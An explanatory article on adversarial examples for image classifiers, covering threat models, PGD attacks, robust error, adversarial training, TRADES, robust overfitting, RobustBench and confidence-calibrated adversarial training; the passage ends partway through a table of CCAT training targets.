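# Adversarial Training as a Baseline Defence, and Whether Confidence-Calibrated Defences Are Harder to Attack

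## What are adversarial examples, and how is a defence against them tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, even though a person sees no difference between the two. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which failed soon after publication. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples labelled with their correct class, has lasted better than most, and researchers usually compare new defences with it.

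In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) proposed a defence that lets the classifier decline inputs on which its confidence is low. They reported that it was harder to attack than adversarial training, meaning that attacks needed more steps, more restarts and a better search method to succeed. Whether that is an advantage depends on how one tests a defence and what the test can show.

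### The classifier and the altered input

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and returns a probability for each class. The input numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so a classifier for it takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten. The network first computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the predicted label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

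Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes brought accuracy down to zero, while random noise about sixteen times larger, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left half of them correctly classified. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor measure of how well a network would withstand an adversary.

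### The threat model

A claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and how far the input may change. Without a limit on the change, any classifier would count as failing, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, since without it no experiment could contradict the defender's claim.

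An attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Defenders normally test against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones.

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute with them freely. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a security mechanism should not depend on keeping its design secret.

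Researchers measure the size of the change with one of four distances and call the permitted maximum ε. The table below lists the sizes Stutz and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from them for a 32-by-32 colour image.

| Limit | What it measures | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 0.03 | the largest change to any single number | shifting all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 0.03 (just under 8 of 255 brightness levels) |
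| L2 ≤ 2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | shifting every number by 0.036, or swinging four numbers all the way from 0 to 1 |
| L1 ≤ 24 | the sum of the absolute changes | shifting every number by 0.008, or swinging 24 numbers all the way |
| L0 ≤ 10 | how many pixels differ | giving any ten of the 1,024 pixels any colour whatever |

An L∞ change alters pixels slightly across the whole image, while an L0 change alters a few pixels conspicuously. Neither should stop a person from recognising the image. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a study in which nearly all of 349 participants still recognised CIFAR-10 images with up to 57 altered pixels. For some networks, altering a single pixel is enough to change the predicted label.

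The L∞ limit is the most popular. It isn't realistic, since a real attacker doesn't have to keep each pixel within 0.03 of its original value. Carlini and colleagues defend such limits because they are precise, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard white-box attack for testing defences. PGD searches for an allowed input that maximises the network's loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Under an L∞ limit, the attack works as follows.

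1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the network forward to get its output, then backward to get the gradient, a list of numbers stating how fast the loss rises as each input number rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and move each input number by a fixed step size α in that direction.
4. Project: bring any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and any number outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.
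5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, y for the correct class and L for the loss:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t), y) )

An attack can use only the sign of the gradient because the L∞ limit applies to each input number separately, so changing one number by less than the limit does not allow a larger change to another.

A two-pixel image can illustrate this. The image is (0.50, 0.40), the classes are cat and dog, and the score for cat exceeds the score for dog by z = 8x₁ − 6x₂ − 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels. For this image z is 0.6, so softmax gives cat, the correct class, a probability of 0.65. With ε = 0.10, the first pixel may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50. If the random start is (0.53, 0.38), the gradient of the loss there is about (−2.2, +1.7), so with α = 0.06 the attack darkens the first pixel by 0.06 and brightens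 the second by 0.06.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Probability of cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0.53, 0.38) | 0.72 | cat |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.44) | (0.47, 0.44) | 0.53 | cat |
| 2 | (0.41, 0.50) | (0.41, 0.50) | 0.33 | dog |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.56) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.31 | dog |

The third step pushes both pixels past the limit, and the projection returns them to the corner of the allowed region. The loss is highest at that corner, and every further step will end there too. An evaluator who stopped after one step would have recorded this image as safe.

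The toy classifier is linear, so the signs of its gradient never change and the attack always moves in the right direction. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, so one run may stop at a local peak of the loss where the label is still correct, while a run from another starting point may find a misclassified input. Evaluators therefore choose a number of iterations (the steps in one run) and a number of restarts (the runs from different starting points). The step size also matters, because a run with steps that are too small ends before it reaches a peak, and a run with steps that are too large jumps back and forth across it.

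These choices have a price. Each iteration takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, so an attack costs roughly

2 × iterations × restarts

passes for each test image. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 iterations and three restarts, or 120 passes per image. *MemLoss* (2025) reports a test with 40 iterations and five restarts, which makes 400. One of the attacks that Stutz and colleagues ran had 200 iterations and 50 restarts. That is 20,000 passes per image, and 20 million over their 1,000 test images. Comparisons between attacks go wrong easily when nobody keeps this account. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, accordingly give every attack in their benchmark, AttackBench, the same budget of forward and backward passes, since an attack with restarts hidden inside it would otherwise beat its rivals by spending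 more.

More computation does not always make an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final values were close together. If a network behaves this way, a modest attack finds nearly everything that PGD can find, but other networks may not behave this way.

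### Robust error and what a measurement of it means

Robust error is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker may alter each of them within the threat model. For N test images xₙ with correct labels yₙ and a classifier f:

robust error = (1/N) · Σₙ max over allowed δ of 1[ f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ ]

The bracket equals 1 if the altered image gets a wrong label and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum, a single successful change δ is enough for an image to count. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any change also counts, because δ = 0 is always allowed. Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus this figure.

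The maximum is hard to compute because nobody can try every permitted change to 3,072 numbers, so an evaluator runs an attack and uses the best change it finds. If the attack succeeds, anyone can check the altered image to confirm the error. If it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may have been too weak to find one, and the evaluator can't tell which. An attack can therefore give only a lower bound on the true error, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature*, and a better attack can raise that bound. Other methods can prove an upper bound, but Carlini and colleagues note that they often work only on networks designed for them, and that heuristic defences often appear far more robust than any defence has so far been proved to be.

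The bound can be far from the true robustness. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on networks defended this way, so the earlier attacks had overstated the defence's robustness. Differences between implementations of the same attack can also distort the result. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks tested, and one variant of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

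A faulty evaluation can sometimes be detected from its results alone. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.03, the most the L∞ limit allows, produces a change with an L2 length of 1.66. The L2 limit of 2 in the table above therefore permits every change that the L∞ limit of 0.03 permits, and more. The true robust error cannot be smaller under that L2 limit, so an evaluation that finds it much smaller has missed adversarial examples.

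Each attack gives a lower bound on the true error, so it makes sense to run several. Many papers list the error rate under each attack and take the highest, which can badly understate the true error. Goodfellow shows this with a test set of two images. One attack fools the classifier on the first image only, and another fools it on the second only. Each has an error rate of 50%, so the highest is 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image. With n images and n attacks that each fool the classifier on a different single image, the highest rate is 1/n and the true error is 100%. The right procedure is to take the worst result for each image across all attacks, then average over the images. The same applies to restarts, since n restarts are in effect n attacks.

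Stutz and colleagues evaluated their defence this way. The same procedure is built into AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. The procedure assumes an attacker who can make many attempts before committing to one. Goodfellow concedes that an attacker who sees the image only at the last moment may not have time to do this.

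### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

The weakness of a fixed ensemble is that its designers had never seen the new defence. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. If a classifier rejects inputs below some confidence threshold, an adaptive attacker looks for wrong answers given with high confidence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the inventors had already tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. A common fault in those tests was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one.

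Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a network first rounds each input number to a coarse grid. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. An attacker who bypasses the rounding will still find adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. Evaluators have tests for gradient masking, but none is conclusive.

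Masked gradients make an attack take more computation without making the network safe, so the computation an attack needs is ambiguous evidence of robustness. Suppose that, under PGD, one defence has a robust error of 50% after 20 iterations and 52% after 1,000, while a second has 20% after 20 iterations and 60% after 1,000. The second looks much stronger in the short test but is weaker in the long one. If its error had levelled off at 40%, it would have been both slower to break and stronger than the first. So when an attack needs more effort against a new defence than against adversarial training, the new defence may be stronger or only slower to break. Needing more iterations is seldom a barrier in itself, since Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 iterations but not 1,000.

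## How does adversarial training work, and why are new defences compared with it?

Adversarial training means attacking the current network at each training step and then training it on the altered images. Versions from 2014 onwards used a one-step attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, which uses PGD as the attack. Researchers who compare a new defence with adversarial training usually mean this form.

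### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the threat model:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct class, δ the change and L the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates in both training and testing. The outer minimum is the training. If the whole expression were close to zero, no permitted change could produce a high loss on those images, whatever the attack. But that guarantee depends on the true maximum, which PGD only approximates, so experiments are needed to show whether a network that resists PGD also resists other attacks.

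For CIFAR-10, with brightness on the scale from 0 to 255, the training loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the current weights, a random start, 7 steps of size 2 and a limit of ε = 8.
3. Give each altered image the label of its original. An altered cat is still a cat.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images and move the weights a little in the direction that reduces it.
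5. Go back to the first step. The weights have changed, so the old adversarial examples are out of date and the attack has to find new ones.

The loop needs no restarts, because each image gets a new random start in each epoch (one pass through the training set).

The two-pixel cat-and-dog classifier described earlier shows how training on an altered image differs from training on the original. Its score for cat over dog was z = 8x₁ − 6x₂ − 1, the original image was (0.50, 0.40), and with ε = 0.10 the attack ended at the corner (0.40, 0.50). We can treat 8, −6 and −1 as the weights and take one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on either image.

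| Weights | Probability of cat, original image | Probability of cat, worst permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| after one step on the original | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| after one step on the altered image | 0.83 | 0.54 |

After the adversarial step, no permitted change can make the network label the cat a dog, whereas some still can after the ordinary step. Training a real network is harder than this single-image example suggests, because the network must withstand attacks on tens of thousands of images at once, and a step that protects one image may make another more vulnerable.

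The training loop aims to lower the maximum loss over all permitted changes, but it uses the gradient at only the one change that PGD found. By Danskin's theorem, following that gradient still lowers the maximum loss if the loss is smooth and PGD has found the change that maximises it. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training, which is the practical justification for the method.

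Their experiments also showed two ways adversarial training can fail. When they trained with a one-step attack at a large ε, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of images that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained a very small network against PGD, it predicted the same class for every input, although the same network could learn to classify clean images accurately. Separating the neighbourhoods around images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, so adversarial training needs a network with more capacity. For CIFAR-10 they used a network ten times wider than the usual model.

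### AT-100% and AT-50%

Mądry and colleagues alter every image in the batch, which makes their method AT-100%. In AT-50% the attack alters half of each batch and leaves the other half clean, so training minimises the sum of two terms:

average of [ max over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ] + average of L(w, x, y)

According to Stutz and colleagues, AT-50% is more accurate on clean images than AT-100% but usually less robust. Their method, CCAT, also trains on batches that are half clean and half adversarial, so a difference between CCAT and AT-100% may be partly due to the clean half. Comparing CCAT with AT-50% controls for this difference in training data.

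### What it costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Seven PGD steps add seven more of each, so AT-100% takes about eight times as much computation, and AT-50%, which attacks only half the images, about four and a half times. Some versions need less computation and keep most of the robustness. The RobustBench benchmark lists several that reach between 41% and 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44% for the original method.

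Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues describe a case in which such a loss is unavoidable. Suppose the only inputs are the numbers 0 and ε, which belong to different classes. An ordinary classifier can learn both. But an attacker with a limit of ε can turn either number into the other, so adversarial training presents the same input with both labels, and the best the classifier can do is predict the more common class everywhere. If that class makes up 60% of the data, the error is 40%. AT-50% does no better, even though half of its training examples are clean.

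That explanation works only where ε is large enough for two classes to overlap. Benchmark designers choose limits at which the true class should stay the same, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2021), and changing pixels by eight brightness levels does not turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. So overlap can't be the main reason for the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Limited capacity and data are more likely reasons, because much larger networks trained on far more images have since recovered most of the lost accuracy.

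Adversarial training also gives little robustness beyond the threat model used in training. For their network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's limit went a little past the training limit, though the same network kept considerable resistance to L2 changes. Athalye and colleagues, citing later work, concluded that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distances. Stutz and colleagues suggest a reason. Adversarial training teaches the network to be confident in the correct class everywhere within ε of a training image, but does not specify how it should behave outside that region. High confidence cannot continue indefinitely in every direction, because the image eventually belongs to another class, so they hypothesise that the network's behaviour just past the limit is arbitrary.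 CCAT is their attempt to act on this hypothesis.

### TRADES

TRADES, the best-known variant, makes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group has a natural error of 12.7% and, under 20 steps of PGD, a boundary error of 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%. Most of the images it gets wrong under attack are ones it classifies correctly without an attack.

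Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, with the two classes alternating in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly has a natural error of zero but a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attacker. Minimising robust error therefore means choosing the second classifier, even though it cannot tell the classes apart.

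TRADES accordingly gives each part its own term in the loss. With several classes it takes this form, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also uses:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL( f(x + δ) ‖ f(x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any permitted change to an image that shifts the network's output, and β sets the weight of this penalty. AT-50% also has a clean term and an adversarial term, but it compares the network's output for the altered image with the correct label, while TRADES compares it with the network's output for the original image. A TRADES network that gets an image wrong therefore incurs no penalty in the second term for getting the altered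 copy wrong in the same way. The attack used during training also maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy.

Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for the best earlier defence. They also won a public competition with about 2,000 submissions. For a time, these results looked like a clear advance over plain adversarial training.

### How adversarial training became the baseline

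New defences are compared with adversarial training in large part because its rivals failed. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined every defence accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, leaving nine. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its inventors had not presented as a defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked each one under the threat model its own inventors had chosen, so nobody could object that the threat model had been changed.

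The seven defences that masked their gradients did so in different ways. Some added a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, to the network. Against these, the attackers ran the network normally in the forward pass but replaced that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Others randomly changed the input or the network at test time, so that a gradient computed on one run was unreliable on the next. The attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A few first passed the image through a long optimisation procedure in which the gradient vanished or exploded. For these, the attackers either approximated the procedure or searched directly among its possible outputs.

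The table shows some of the results. The data and limits differ from row to row, so each row compares a defence only with what was earlier claimed for it.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the inventors' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| transforming the input before classification | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
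| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of bits), with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Both defences that did not obstruct gradients were forms of adversarial training. One, a variant that uses adversarial examples from a previously trained network, had only about 15% accuracy at an ε where the original method, from Mądry's group, kept more than 70%. However, the variant's inventors had tested it with a strong attack and had not claimed a higher accuracy. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the original method's accuracy below the published figure, and they noted that Mądry's group had already run the usual checks for masked gradients.

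The thermometer encoding result is the most instructive for judging a new defence. Combining the encoding with adversarial training appeared to raise robust accuracy to 80%, far above adversarial training alone, but under a better attack the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. The encoding had hidden the gradient from the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist a poor attack. In the inventors' own tests, adversarial examples made on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%. This was a warning, because it meant that an attacker with no access to the model's internals had done better than one with full access. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training also gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

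The original method has also held up well against later attacks. Mądry's group reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks, lists 44.04%, less than two percentage points lower. This stability makes the method a good baseline for new defences. Croce and colleagues say that researchers also commonly test new attacks on the public networks of Mądry's and Zhang's groups, and warn that some attacks may now be too closely fitted to those two.

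### Early stopping and the strength of the baseline

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tested whether the variants published since 2017 were better than plain adversarial training, or only looked better because researchers had compared them with a badly trained version of it.

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group and measured robust error on the test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on the training images kept falling, so the network was learning to resist attacks on the images it had seen while becoming easier to attack on new ones. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every dataset they tried. It is surprising because ordinary deep networks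 rarely get worse on test images when they train for longer.

| Dataset and L∞ limit | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The remedy is to stop training early and keep the network from the best epoch. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES, using the same architecture and the same 20-step attack as Zhang's group. TRADES also needed early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code, the robust error was 44.1% at the best epoch and 50.6% at the end of training. The apparent advantage of TRADES over adversarial training came largely from the choice of epoch.

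Choosing the epoch with the lowest test error uses the test images to select the network, which makes the error look lower than it should. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and stopped training when the error on those was lowest. With a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch chosen with the test images, so the effect was small. They also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights and blanking out parts of the images, but none did better than early stopping alone. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images made a clear improvement, reducing the error to 40.2%.

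Plain adversarial training with early stopping still performs about as well as TRADES under stronger attacks. On RobustBench, it has 53.42% robust accuracy and TRADES has 53.08%. However, the early-stopped network there is twice as wide, so this result is weaker evidence than the original test, which used equal architectures. Rice and colleagues extend their conclusion to virtually all the recent variants, but their most direct comparison is with TRADES. For the others, they rely more on figures published by the variants' inventors.

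### RobustBench and the current records

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to test all defences the same way. The maintainers run the AutoAttack ensemble on every entry themselves, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 for the main CIFAR-10 list and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes. They mark entries that used extra training images, lower an entry's score if anyone finds a better attack, and flag entries for which the standard test looks unreliable. One flagged defence, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), scored 18.5% in the standard test and 7.4% after 30 restarts of a black-box attack.

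The ranking excludes three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, for instance because they round the input
- classifiers that use randomness, so that the same image may get different answers
- classifiers that run an optimisation procedure on each input before answering

Croce and colleagues justify the exclusions by arguing that such defences, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Testing them properly takes an adaptive attack for each one, and there is no standard way to produce such attacks. Randomised defences also need a new definition of robust accuracy, because their output varies from run to run. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the ranking. Adversarial training is prominent in it partly because the rules exclude other kinds of defence.

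Robust accuracy varies widely even among the admitted defences. Several methods from 2019 and 2020, some of them accepted at leading conferences, score below 1%. As of April 2026, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) held first place on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained network. The next entry adds an operation to that network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored higher than the original network in the standard test, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

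| CIFAR-10 entry, L∞ limit 8/255 | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| the same network with the added operation | 300 million synthetic | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| adversarial training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
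| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues), limit 0.031 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The top five entries are all adversarially trained networks or additions to one. No entry on the list dates from 2025 or 2026, so the CIFAR-10 record had stood for nearly two years. On ImageNet, the record in mid-2024 was just under 60%. The leading CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy is only about a point below that of the ordinary network in the table, but the leading network is far larger and was trained on far more images. An attacker can still defeat it on more than a quarter of the test images.

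The basic method has stayed the same, and progress has come mainly from scale and training details. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) reports that the record without extra images rose from 44.04% to 61.10% between 2018 and 2022. The last gain, from 60.07% to 61.10%, came from a change of architecture that also cut the number of parameters from 267 million to 147 million.

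### What a fair comparison requires

Extra training data or a larger network can decide a comparison between defences. RobustBench lists *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) twice with the same architecture, and its robust accuracy is 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them, a larger difference than most claimed improvements. Network size matters about as much. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) appears with three networks trained with the same 100 million synthetic images, and its robust accuracy ranges from 58.50% for the smallest to 66.10% for the largest. A new defence therefore needs a baseline with the same architecture and the same data.

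The training budget also has to match, including the effort put into choosing settings. If both methods train for 200 epochs but only the new one keeps its best epoch, the comparison measures the effect of early stopping. Both methods should be able to select their best epoch, using images set aside for that purpose.

Comparisons can also mislead when defences are tested with different numbers of attack steps. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% robust accuracy under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. A rival defence tested with 7 steps but compared with the 45.8% figure would look about four points better than it would in a matched comparison. Results can also differ between implementations of the same nominal attack. When Rice and colleagues used their own version of 20-step PGD, the robust errors of TRADES and plain adversarial training rose to 45.0% and 43.2%, respectively,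 and these increases were about as large as the difference between the two methods.

A fair comparison requires, at a minimum, the same number of attack steps against each defence, and the attack must also suit the defence. If a classifier rejects doubtful inputs, an attack that only tries to make the correct class lose wastes its steps, and the classifier seems more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues also warn against counting effort at all, arguing that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

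Finally, both classifiers need the option to reject inputs, because rejecting inputs helps a classifier avoid errors. Stutz and colleagues point out that this also holds for networks with standard adversarial training. They therefore set a confidence threshold at which a classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it classifies correctly. The RobustBench ranking is unsuitable for this comparison because it does not account for rejection and counts an altered image as a success only if the classifier names the correct class.

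Allowing both methods to reject inputs does not make them equally able to benefit from it. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks are markedly underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their predicted probabilities imply. If a network gives many clean images only moderate confidence, a threshold that keeps 99% of them must be low, and altered images will pass it more easily. This could be seen as a defect of adversarial training or as a handicap imposed by the rejection rule. Either way, it is a difference in how the networks assign confidence, and it can exist even if an attacker can change the predicted class equally often in both.

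The most general objection to published comparisons is that researchers tune their own defence carefully but not the baseline, which they have little reason to improve. On CIFAR-10, using an overtrained baseline instead of one stopped early adds eight points to a new defence's apparent advantage. The new methods may also have had too little attention, and might improve with further tuning. Early stopping improved TRADES by about six points, but its advantage disappeared when the baseline was stopped early too.

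The objection applies equally to claims about attack effort. An overtrained network has a higher robust error, which means that attacks succeed on more images, and they may well do so in fewer steps. Attacking a new defence would then seem to take more iterations and restarts than attacking an adversarially trained network, but a baseline stopped at the right epoch would also have taken more to attack than the overtrained one.

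## How does confidence-calibrated adversarial training work, and what robustness does it report?

A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an input. It usually does so when its confidence, the largest class probability, is below a threshold τ, and a person or a slower system can then take over. Any classifier can use this rule, but confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) depends on it because it trains the network to reject altered images rather than label them correctly. The network learns to give these images nearly equal probabilities for all classes, so that its confidence falls below τ.

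### Confidence inside and outside the ε-ball

Adversarial training constrains a network only inside each training image's ε-ball, the set of all images within ε of it. To see how networks behave outside the ball, Stutz and colleagues took photographs of house numbers from SVHN, moved each one in a direction found by an attack, and plotted the probability of every class along the way. The adversarially trained network, trained with ε = 0.03, usually switched to a wrong class at some point, often just past that limit, and was about as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one. A confidence threshold is of little use against such errors. In the CCAT network, the probabilities became nearly equal after a very small change and mostly stayed that way beyond 0.03.

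They also blended a handwritten 2 gradually into a 7. The adversarially trained network was confident in some class at every stage, even for blends that resemble no digit. The CCAT network was confident only for blends close to the original 2 or 7.

The argument for low confidence is that, unlike high confidence, it can extend in all directions without contradiction, because a network can assign equal probabilities everywhere between images of different classes. But CCAT, like standard adversarial training, trains only within the ε-ball. Outside it, training neither pushes the network away from equal probabilities nor penalizes it for departing from them. Whether low confidence extends that far has to be tested experimentally, and the answer may differ between datasets.

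### The training algorithm

CCAT is a modification of AT-50%. One round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images (100 in the experiments) and split it into two halves.
2. For each image x in the first half, with correct class y, search for the permitted change δ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class: δ = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ).
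3. Add δ to the image to get the altered copy.
4. Compute a weight λ from the size of the change: λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
5. Build the target probabilities for the altered copy: λ · one-hot(y) + (1 − λ)/K. Here K is the number of classes, and one-hot(y) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
6. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and these targets for the altered half, add the ordinary loss for the clean half, and update the weights.
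7. Return to the first step.

Only the second, fourth and fifth steps differ from AT-50%.

The second step changes the attack's objective. PGD-CE, the usual form of PGD, minimises the probability of the correct class, whereas PGD-Conf, the attack in CCAT, maximises confidence in a wrong class. Suppose the confidence threshold τ is 0.6 and two changes to an image are available. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and each of the nine wrong classes 0.11. The second gives the correct class 0.35 and a single wrong class 0.65. The first scores better under PGD-CE's objective, but the classifier rejects the resulting image because its confidence is only 0.11. The second scores better under PGD-Conf's objective, and its confidence of 0.65 passes the threshold.

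The fourth and fifth steps lower the target confidence as the change grows. The exponent ρ controls how quickly it falls, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. For ten classes and ε = 0.03, the formulas give these targets:

| Largest change to any value | λ | Correct class | Each wrong class | Correct class if ρ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.029 | 0.97 |
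| 0.003 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 0.91 |
| 0.006 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 | 0.82 |
| 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

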